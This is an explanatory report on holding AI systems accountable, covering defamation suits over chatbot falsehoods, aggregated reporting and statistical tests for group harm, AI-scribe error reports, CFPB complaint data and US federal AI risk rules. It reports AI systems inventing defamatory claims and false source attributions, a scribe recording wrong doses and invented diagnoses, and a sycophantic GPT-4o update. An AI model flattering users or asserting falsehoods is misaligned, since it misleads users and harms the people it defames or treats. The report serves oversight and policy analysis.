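In the first of his two suits, Starbuck sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the January 6 riot. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling for others to rely on.

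He sued Google that October. Starbuck says Google's AI produced output stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this output while claiming that the AI produced falsehoods. The objection is fair, because a chatbot can invent figures about its own use just as it can invent crimes. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. She noted that Starbuck may later find it hard to prove who received the statements.

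**Keene v. Google.** On September 14, 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene's case go ahead on three of four statements. He distinguished it from Walters's case because someone who searches for a person's net worth wants a fact and has not asked an AI to write anything, and many users would see no reason to check the linked page. Durkin did not decide whether Google's disclaimer would have changed this, because the two sides disagree about whether it appeared. On October 14, Keene filed an expanded complaint that includes the statements from 2026. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and appears to ask for $250 million in a later passage.

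No US court has yet ordered a provider to pay damages in any of these four disputes. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) reported two more lawsuits in June, which allege that AI systems mischaracterised people rather than invented facts about them.

### Does liability discourage companies from listening?

A report to the provider can change the outcome of a US case, especially for a public figure. Until someone complains, the provider's staff probably don't know that the system is making a particular false statement. If they learn of it and do nothing, a court may infer that they were reckless. Adams contrasted Starbuck's case with Walters on this point, because Starbuck says he warned Google before any of the 22 statements appeared.

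Google replied that Starbuck had not shown what his letters said, and that they had reached its lawyers, not the engineers responsible for the AI. The second point could matter at trial because a plaintiff must prove that the particular people responsible for a publication acted with actual malice, and it isn't obvious who those people are when no one wrote or approved the sentence. Adams deferred both points until the parties have exchanged evidence.

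A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to make reporting difficult, because any complaint that staff log but don't resolve could become evidence in a lawsuit. Keene now cites Google's apologies as evidence against it, which gives other companies a reason to be less candid when they answer complaints.

But a company can't avoid notice by removing a web form. Starbuck gave notice through public posts and letters to the legal department. A private plaintiff may need to prove only carelessness, and a company that offers no way to report serious errors could look careless for that reason alone. Early reports also let a company stop a false statement before someone loses hundreds of contracts because of it. On balance, a company is probably in a better legal position if it opens a channel, provided that the people who run it can get the system changed. If they can only apologise, the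 company may be worse off than with no channel.

It is harder to decide whether a report of one false statement should count as notice of different ones. If Starbuck told Google that its AI had falsely accused him of assault, did Google then know that the AI might falsely accuse him of shooting someone? Google could say that it can't foresee each new false claim. Starbuck could answer that repeated false claims about the same man are a pattern, and that Google could have blocked his name until it found the cause.

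If a court accepted Starbuck's answer, companies would have a strong reason to block names at the first complaint, even when the complaint is wrong. Durkin did not let Keene pursue a claim over the statement that he had been convicted of drug trafficking. Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, although the conviction was later expunged. If companies removed everything people complained about, some true and important information would disappear. A provider therefore has to investigate each request, which costs far more than receiving it.

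European law leaves companies less choice. The duty to correct inaccurate personal data doesn't depend on malice, and it still applies if a company doesn't read its mail. The Munich judges also reasoned that only Google could change the system to correct its summaries, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

Neither legal system requires a company to look for a common cause behind several complaints. Keene and Wolf River both say that AI Overviews attributed false claims to web pages that did not contain them. A legal department that treats each complaint as a separate dispute could settle both cases without investigating why the same fault occurred twice.

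## Turning individual reports into evidence, 2025 and 2026

James Keene and Wolf River Electric both complained that Google's AI summaries attributed false claims to web pages that did not contain them. An office that received both complaints could have noticed the shared fault, and further reports could have shown which kinds of search produced it. Dai and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting as collecting reports about one system from the people it affects and analysing them together to evaluate it. They wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

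### Who reports, who analyses and who acts

Each mechanism covers one "evaluated system", such as a chatbot or a loan model that several banks use. The people who can report are its affected population, which may include people who never use the system, such as patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker. An administrator runs the mechanism in three steps:

1. People report specific experiences with the system.
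2. The administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, looking for patterns in how the system behaves.
3. If the analysis reaches a result that calls for action, the administrator acts.

The third step makes the mechanism similar to a monitoring control. For example, a benefit office could decide that if self-employed claimants send far more than their share of reports about wrong fraud flags, it will stop writing to them based on a flag alone.

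The administrator can be the provider, the deployer or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

| Administrator | What it knows | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | When it changed the system, and much of how it works | Correct or withdraw the system | It can narrow the scope, ignore the findings or keep them secret |
| Deployer | How its own staff use the system | Change its rules for using the system and press the provider for a fix | It does not control the product |
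| Outside body | Little beyond the reports | Apply pressure through the press or the courts | It cannot correct the system, and its funding may run out |

A provider can act fastest, so it is a suitable place to report faults that it also wants to fix. An outside body is safer where the organisation gains from its own mistakes, as benefit agencies did when they collected debts that people did not owe. But outside projects often don't last. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

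### Vaccine reports and consumer complaints

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, already turns individual reports into evidence. Patients can report suspected side effects, and vaccine manufacturers and health professionals have a duty to report. One report proves little, since some people who fall ill after a vaccination would have fallen ill anyway. Analysts look for side effects that appear unusually often with one vaccine, and such a pattern leads to further research and public notices.

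Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), companies responded on time to 99.6% of the complaints they received in 2025. A complaint can bring the person a remedy, which a VAERS report alone does not. In one example from the CFPB's *Four million complaints*, a credit reporting company removed incorrect information from a service member's file after the bureau contacted it.

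Dai and colleagues probably overstate the case when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the complaint database have not led to enforcement or legislation. The CFPB's *Life cycle of enforcement action* lists consumer complaints first among the sources that may lead the bureau to open an investigation. In an archived page, *How we use complaint data*, the bureau said it analysed complaints to help it supervise companies, enforce the law and write better rules. *How FTC CFPB use consumer complaint data*, a blog post by the compliance vendor PerformLine, quotes Chris D'Angelo, who used to work at the bureau, as saying that complaints "factored heavily into the enforcement actions that we brought".

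None of these sources names a case that began with a pattern in the database. The bureau's January 2025 order against Equifax dealt with errors in credit reports, a frequent subject of complaints, but that overlap does not show that complaints prompted the order. Ankura's *Analyzing 10 years of CFPB enforcement activity* notes that some investigations never lead to a public case, so public records can't settle the question. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that complaints have informed enforcement. The bureau says only that complaints may justify an investigation, whereas VAERS reports are routinely searched for patterns.

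A VAERS report concerns a particular vaccine, while a CFPB complaint concerns a company, which may use dozens of models. A rise in complaints about a bank therefore doesn't show which model, if any, is at fault.

### Testing whether one group is harmed more often

A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud can't tell whether the system makes more mistakes about people like her. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes to find out by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects, and repeating the comparison whenever a new report arrives.

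Suppose self-employed people make up 20% of the claimants a fraud system scores but send half the reports of wrong flags. The reports alternate between the self-employed and other claimants, starting with a report from someone who isn't self-employed. A simple version of the test compares two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that self-employed people send 20% of reports, as they would if all claimants were equally likely to be harmed and to report it. The alternative is that they send 50%.

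A report from a self-employed claimant is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. A report from anyone else is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. The office multiplies these figures together as reports arrive to get the likelihood ratio, and raises an alarm when the ratio passes 20.

The limit of 20 allows for repeated checks. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the ratio has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the office checks it. An ordinary test repeated every month doesn't cap the overall chance of a false alarm in this way.

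Self-employed people might also be readier to complain. If they report the same harm 1.5 times as readily as everyone else, the share to expect from them without any extra harm is:

(0.2 × 1.5) ÷ (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8) = 27.3%

The table shows the ratio under each assumption.

| Reports so far | Ratio if all groups report equally | Ratio if the group may report 1.5 times as readily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
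| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| 14 | **22.7** | 5.1 |
| 26 | 331 | **20.3** |

The alarm comes after 14 reports in the first case and 26 in the second. If a greater readiness to complain explained the whole pattern, self-employed claimants would have to report four times as readily as everyone else.

Dai and colleagues define the allowance slightly differently, comparing a group with the average for the whole population, including the group itself. With an allowance of 1.5, the expected share is then 30%, and the alarm comes after 36 reports.

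The general version of the test flags a group when its share of reports is more than β times its share of the population. The administrator then has to decide how much of the excess could come from reporting habits. If the group sends at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the population average, its members' risk of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

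The result depends on several assumptions:

- The administrator knows each group's share of the people the system affects. A benefit office has these figures, but a charity that collects reports about a bank may not.
- The administrator has chosen a realistic value for b, which the reports alone can't reveal.
- Reports arrive independently of one another, from a mix of people that stays the same. The researchers say the test can work under looser conditions.
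- Someone has listed the groups in advance, although they may overlap, so that a person can count as a woman, as self-employed and as a self-employed woman.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the limit has to rise in proportion to the number of groups. With 29 groups, the limit in the example would be 580 instead of 20. Because each pair of reports multiplies the ratio by about 1.56, the higher limit would only delay the alarm from 14 reports to 30.

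Dai and colleagues tried two methods. The first counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a margin that allows for chance and repeated checks. Its strict form guarantees a limit on false alarms from the first report, while its approximate form does so only in the long run. The second, a "betting" test, resembles the likelihood ratio above. It weights each new report based on earlier ones, so nobody has to guess in advance what share of reports the group might send, such as 50%.

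### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first applied the test to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Early in 2021 doctors described individual cases, and later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The test covered 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% chance of any false alarm and β set at 2. The table shows the date in 2021 when each version of the test flagged the two groups, and how many reports in total had arrived by then.

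| Version | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
| Counting, strict | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |

The dates for boys are later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Dai and colleagues think such a test could have identified the problem with less data than the original studies needed.

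The comparison favours the test in some ways. The researchers knew which illness to look for, but an analyst in January 2021 would not have known this. They also had to estimate how many young men had received a vaccine by multiplying the separate figures for age and sex. Their choice of β also assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the whole population's rate for reports of any kind.

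The mortgage study was harder, with 115 groups and smaller differences between them. The data came from 2019 applications to three large US lenders. Journalists at The Markup had found that lenders refused some racial groups more often even when applicants' finances looked similar. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports from refused applicants under three patterns of behaviour. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test. Relative risk compares the rate of harm in the first group flagged with the average rate across all applicants.

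| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups at higher risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm in question. When β was raised from 1.2 to 1.8, the test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports, and in one of the 100 runs under the first pattern it had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later.

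The approximate counting test was faster but less reliable. With β at 1.6 and reports mostly from people with poor finances, it stopped after 271 reports on average. The groups it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05, so an administrator who acted on the alarm would have investigated a group with almost no excess harm.

Even a correct alarm would not prove discrimination, because lenders consider factors besides debt, such as past repayments, that the simulated reports did not include. An alarm gives an investigator a reason to ask the lender for its full records.

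### Clinicians' reports about an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines reports about one such product, Abridge, at a large US hospital system. Doctors who had chosen to use it could type comments in the app about a particular note. The study covered June 2024 to October 2025.

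| | Number |
|---|---|
| Appointments | 50,123 |
| Doctors using the scribe | 470 |
| Written comments | 467 |
| Doctors who wrote any | 55 |
| Comments from the most active doctor | 151 |

Software grouped comments with similar meanings. The researchers read the groups, removed 77 comments that were praise, fragments or otherwise unrelated to safety, and regrouped the remaining 390. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, or left out details of how a patient should gradually change a dose. Other comments described invented diagnoses, statements attributed to the wrong person, and missing parts of conversations about the risks of surgery. Such errors can harm a patient if another doctor later relies on the note.

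The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come largely from one specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at other subjects. The finding about medication errors doesn't depend on a few doctors who commented often. When the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, which affected five doctors, medication errors still made up 21 of the remaining 101 comments, about the same share as before. The sleep group shrank to 13.

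Doctors commented on 0.93% of appointments, but the scribe's error rate may be different because a doctor may correct a wrong dose without reporting it, and 415 of the 470 doctors wrote nothing. Some comments also concerned style. The researchers describe their results as signals that safety problems exist, and say that measuring the size of the risk needs further data. Checking a random sample of notes against recordings could provide that data, and the reports suggest paying close attention to medication.

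A separate survey of users of several scribes drew 428 responses from 279 doctors. Some said the scribe wrote accurate notes and prevented typing mistakes, while others described false immunisation records or said extensive editing added to their work. The survey picked up good experiences that doctors otherwise have little reason to report, but it could not link an opinion to a particular note.

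The scribe study only analyzed feedback, while *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also describes how a team responded to it. Users of Hyperscribe, another clinical documentation tool, sent 107 comments from September to December 2025, and the project team linked each one to an investigation record. In one case, engineers rewrote the tool's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. In others, the tool was working as designed, and the team explained this to the clinician. One comment led the team to investigate why one patient's data had appeared in another's record, and the cause was still unclear. A single report of that kind is enough to justify action, and waiting for a pattern would be a mistake.

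### People who do not report

A test that relies on reports can miss harm to the people who are least likely to send them. Allowing for a higher reporting rate, as in the example above, guards against false alarms about groups that complain readily, but it doesn't help detect harm to groups that rarely report. If self-employed claimants received twice as many wrong flags as other people but were half as likely to report them, they would send exactly 20% of the reports, and the test could not detect the problem however many reports arrived. Studies of existing reporting systems, which Dai and colleagues cite, have found that groups differ both in how much they report and in which problems they report.

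Small groups face a further delay. Suppose a group makes up 2% of claimants and sends 5% of reports, so it is over-represented 2.5 times, like the self-employed claimants. If every twentieth report comes from the group, the alarm comes after 200 reports instead of 14.

An administrator can partly answer this objection by seeking out groups that do not report, for example by telephoning a random sample of people who received a flag and reported nothing. Their answers would give an estimate of how readily each group reports. This is the same remedy as reviewing unappealed benefit decisions, and it costs more than waiting for reports. Without it, the administrator cannot tell from a lack of reports whether the system treats a group's members well.

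One reason people don't report errors is the effort it takes. In the scribe study, most doctors didn't comment, even though they could do so in the app they were already using. Members of the public often have to find a form first, and the form itself can discourage them. In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings telling people not to submit a complaint about a credit report unless they had already filed a dispute with the credit reporting agency. It also required people to agree to statements about their eligibility, which the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) calls onerous.

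An administrator could ask people for less information. The subgroup test needs only the groups a person belongs to and the fact that something went wrong. An administrator can also use records that people already produce. Dai and colleagues suggest including a scribe's edit history, which would show a corrected dose even if the doctor never commented on it. But an edit doesn't always indicate an error, because a doctor may also rewrite a correct sentence to suit her style.

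### False and coordinated reports

Easy reporting also makes abuse easier. If four people posing as self-employed claimants sent the first four reports in the worked example, the ratio would reach 2.5⁴ = 39 and set off the alarm. The guarantee against false alarms covers only those that arise by chance, so it doesn't protect against coordinated false reports.

The CFPB believes it has this kind of problem. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. In an account of its reforms, the CFPB says that complaints about credit reporting alone grew from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It blames firms that charge to repair credit records, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that file complaints for people. It concludes that it can't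 rely on the data to understand the market or consumers' experiences.

Consumer groups dispute this. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* says that the bureau gave no evidence of widespread abuse and did not explain how it would tell abuse from legitimate concerns. Some of the bureau's figures support the critics. The three national credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with "non-monetary relief", which can mean a corrected record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. But the bureau says that companies used this category in different ways, so the number can't show how many complaints were justified.

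A complaint drafted by an AI tool may still be true, so administrators need to distinguish a harmed person who needed help with a form from a firm that sent the same text a thousand times. Checking identities helps them detect such firms. The CFPB now verifies the email address and mobile number of anyone who creates an account, and asks third parties to disclose their involvement. Administrators can also merge near-identical reports, require a minimum number of reports before raising an alarm, and check a random sample against the system's logs.

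Confirming who sent a report does not show that the report is accurate. These two kinds of verification were confused in August 2026, when the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints. The bureau said the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and could harm companies' reputations. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that the bureau published an account only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer, and that companies could publish their side next to it.

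These checks excluded strangers, as Pluta says, but did not establish whether a customer's account was accurate. The complaints are also not a representative sample, as the bureau says. Littwin (2016) noted the same limit but argued that they can still be a valuable source for rules and enforcement. An analyst can't use an unrepresentative collection to work out how many customers a bank has wronged, but she can use it to learn that a particular thing happened to several of them and to decide where to look next.

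### Privacy

A useful report may contain a diagnosis, a bank balance or a private conversation with a chatbot. People who fear that others will see these details may leave them out or not report at all. Checking for false reports increases the risk of exposure, because the administrator has to know who sent each report.

The CFPB's former practice offers a partial answer. According to its *How we share complaint data*, the CFPB published a consumer's story only with their consent, which they could withdraw, and only after taking reasonable steps to remove identifying details. The company received the name and account number it needed to deal with the complaint, but the public did not.

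An administrator can separate the stages in the same way. A few staff check identities, analysts receive the reports without names, and the public sees only totals and findings. People in small groups are still hard to keep anonymous. If a hospital publishes that both of its reports from patients aged over 90 concerned one clinic, colleagues may guess who sent them. Merging small groups into larger ones protects these patients but can hide a fault that affects only them. The mortgage study left out groups with fewer than 0.1% of applicants, so its test could not have flagged them.

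### Reports that nobody has to act on

A reporting mechanism can find a real pattern without leading to any change. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected data from YouTube users through a browser extension, RegretsReporter. The foundation found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos users regretted watching, and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Dai and colleagues cite this as a weakness of outside administrators. They also warn that a provider running its own mechanism could avoid accountability by not disclosing its findings.

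Publicity sometimes leads a company to act on reports when it has no duty to. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of complaints spreading online, although its own monitoring also contributed. The fault affected many users at once, produced funny screenshots and could be fixed quickly. Around the same time, posts on Reddit described people who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI to those reports. They acknowledge that this problem was more complex, and suggest that scattered personal stories also put less pressure on the company than a wave of similar posts.

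FairFare, a tool that gathers data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had more success. Drivers already suspected that companies underpaid them, and the combined figures helped them organise and contributed to new legislation. The people who supplied the data had an organisation that could use the results.

A public authority with the power to act may not use it. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) counts 47 enforcement cases that the bureau's current leadership had dismissed or terminated, against one that it had started. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, and the count doesn't measure how strong each case was, but it shows that enforcement can fall sharply while complaints double. Publishing consumers' stories gave outsiders a way to respond. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes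 repeatedly using the complaints to report on companies' conduct. The bureau still collects the stories and shares complaint information with other agencies, but journalists can no longer get new ones through the database.

Agreeing on the response beforehand is a better safeguard than publicity. A hospital's contract could require the scribe's provider to investigate within ten days if five doctors report wrong doses, and let the hospital switch the product off if the provider doesn't. Counting doctors instead of comments would prevent one prolific reporter from triggering the clause. A charity has no such contract, so it needs a regulator, a court or a newspaper willing to use its findings.

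### Flaw disclosure and incident databases

Several existing channels also collect reports about AI from outside the provider. One is flaw disclosure, in which someone who finds a fault in an AI system tells the people responsible. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues reviewed its legal background and current methods, and supplied a sample form and a workflow for handling reports. Another is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

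| Channel | Who can report | What it accepts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw disclosure | Depends on the programme; some invite only chosen testers | A specific fault in a system | The provider usually considers that fault on its own |
| AI Incident Database | Any member of the public | Separate incidents involving any AI system, mostly from the news | A public record, with no duty on the provider |
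| OECD monitor | Software gathers news stories from around the world | News events involving AI | A public record that analysts can count and classify |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Anyone whom one particular system affects | Specific experiences with that system | Joint analysis, and action if it finds a serious pattern |

The news-based collections work at a different scale from the other two channels. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry contains nothing that would help an engineer measure how often the software misidentifies people. Analysts can count such entries by type and severity, but a rising count may reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more interest from journalists.

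Wolf River's dispute with Google became news, so it could enter either collection. If a chatbot linked a person's name to a crime in one private conversation, the case would probably never appear in the OECD monitor. That person could send a flaw report to the provider, but the provider might block that answer without checking how many other people had the same problem.

Dai and colleagues think a mechanism that aggregates reports should probably adopt many of the procedures used in flaw disclosure. A form that asks for the exact prompt, the date and the system version takes longer to complete, which will put some people off. But once a pattern appears, engineers need those details to reproduce the fault and check that a correction worked. An administrator could accept a short report from everyone and ask for these details only from people whose reports fit a pattern.

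## How intake risk assessments set monitoring controls, 2023 to 2026

A hospital can make an AI scribe's supplier investigate repeated dosage errors if someone wrote that duty into the contract before the hospital began using the product. Most monitoring depends on such early choices, including who is responsible for it and what to measure. Someone also has to record a baseline at the start, because it is hard to reconstruct later. Reviewers can make these choices during an intake risk assessment. Canada has required these assessments for new federal systems since 2020, and SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for US banks, called for closer checks on the models that mattered most. From 2023, US officials applied the idea to AI in general, at first only as advice.

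### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the main part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation governs its systems by deciding who is responsible for them, how often to review them and how much checking each one needs, given the risk the organisation is willing to accept. Staff map a system by describing its purpose, setting and limits, and estimating how likely and severe each possible harm is. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

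Staff choose what to measure based on the risks they find while mapping, starting with the most serious. They record any risks that they can't or won't measure. In the Playbook, a companion guide, NIST suggests that they justify each omission and compare the system's performance before and after deployment.

NIST asks organisations to monitor how an AI system functions and behaves once it is in use. Users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should use what it learns when it evaluates the system. The organisation's post-deployment plan should also cover overrides, incidents, changes to the system and its retirement. Someone should be clearly responsible for switching the system off if its results don't fit its intended use.

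NIST's framework is voluntary, and organisations may use only the parts that suit them. It sets no error limits or monitoring frequencies, so a benefit office could follow it closely and still accept fraud flags that are wrong three times in four. Two years after its publication, participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops were still asking whether monitoring should depend on a system's risk level, how often to monitor and what should prompt a re-evaluation. NIST is revising the framework.

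### Which federal uses count as high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, made many of these practices compulsory for the agencies' riskier systems. Its memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

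- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include detecting fraud in government services, deciding on benefits and loans, assessing patients' risks, screening job applicants and using facial recognition in public places. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

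OMB does not define "a principal basis", but it says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so a fraud flag could still be one of them even if a caseworker reviews the case.

M-25-21 doesn't cover systems that only follow human-written rules. A federal agency could therefore use such a system to average people's annual income, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, without applying any of the memo's safeguards. Canada's directive covers some systems of this kind. M-25-21 also excludes national security systems and gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

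Much of this came from M-24-10, a memo OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024. M-25-21 merged the earlier memo's separate labels for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, according to *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* from FedScoop, a federal technology news site. OMB kept the "principal basis" test, the presumed categories, most of the required practices and a deadline for agencies to stop using noncompliant systems.

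### The impact assessment and the other duties

An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys an AI system for a high-impact use. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare the system with the agency's existing process. If the agency chooses metrics, they can later serve as a baseline. The assessment also covers the data, the costs, possible harm to rights and privacy, and a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

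The impact assessment is one of seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do | How far the duty goes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes | If the supplier withholds the model, the agency can test its outputs |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it | The agency decides how often |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for adverse effects and for changes in the system, its data or its context | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
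| Training | Teach operators to interpret the outputs | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use | A fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

As in Canada's directive, agencies have to choose the error limits, frequencies and alarm thresholds for monitoring themselves.

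OMB recommends collecting feedback through methods such as open comment forms, surveys after a transaction and public hearings. These methods don't replace the appeal route. OMB encourages agencies to check whether a survey needs OMB clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information the government may demand from the public. That check could delay a feedback form.

### Pilots, waivers and termination

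Agencies had 365 days to put the seven practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless it was a pilot or had a waiver.

A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must let people opt in and out where possible, and must still apply the seven practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months.

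A waiver excuses a system from one or more practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

### What agencies reported at the deadline

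Federal agencies had an AI risk management deadline of April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public inventories of AI uses. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment" |
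| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
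| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply and had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline probably had some effect, since agencies withdrew several systems around that date. No one can calculate an overall compliance rate, because some agencies published nothing and the General Services Administration's inventory did not list risk levels. A completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer. NASA's spokesperson gave a different impression of one system than the agency's inventory did.

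Reclassifying a system exempts it from the seven practices, as retiring it would, but the agency can keep using it. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a general office assistant such as Copilot is often not a principal basis for any decision or action. An inventory entry usually contains too little information for outsiders to judge whether a change was correct.

FedScoop found few waivers in use. One, at the Department of Energy, was for a document search tool that the department did not rate as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because a lower rating is easier to get. A chief AI officer has to renew a waiver every year, but an official can lower a rating with one written explanation and no renewals.

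### Ratings that went down

Before the deadline, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, FedScoop reported. Homeland Security rated 23% of its uses as high-impact, Justice 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%. None of the four uses that HHS had given one of the older risk labels in 2024 appeared as high-impact in the new inventory.

One of the four helped staff with a backlog of forms about the safety of children released from the department's care. In the 2024 entry, HHS said the AI would recommend which forms to deal with first. A very similar entry in the later inventory doesn't mention priorities, and HHS argued that the tool only checks that forms are complete and extracts facts from them. If HHS dropped the ranking, a lower rating may be justified. But if the tool leaves a reported injury out of its extract, a busy team could still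 overlook an urgent case. The department's two-sentence published justification did not address that risk.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deleted the safeguard entries for a licence plate reader and moved it back to "pilot" status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also revealed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed this.

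The same review led to one higher rating, for an airport screening tool called Answer Engine. Its entry described safeguards but marked an appeal process as "not applicable". ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to try to evade the authorities. The inventory lists no reason, so the retirement can't be counted as a success for the new rules.

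The concern about narrow definitions predates M-25-21. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the think tank New America, made the same criticism of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory.

### Uses missing from the inventory

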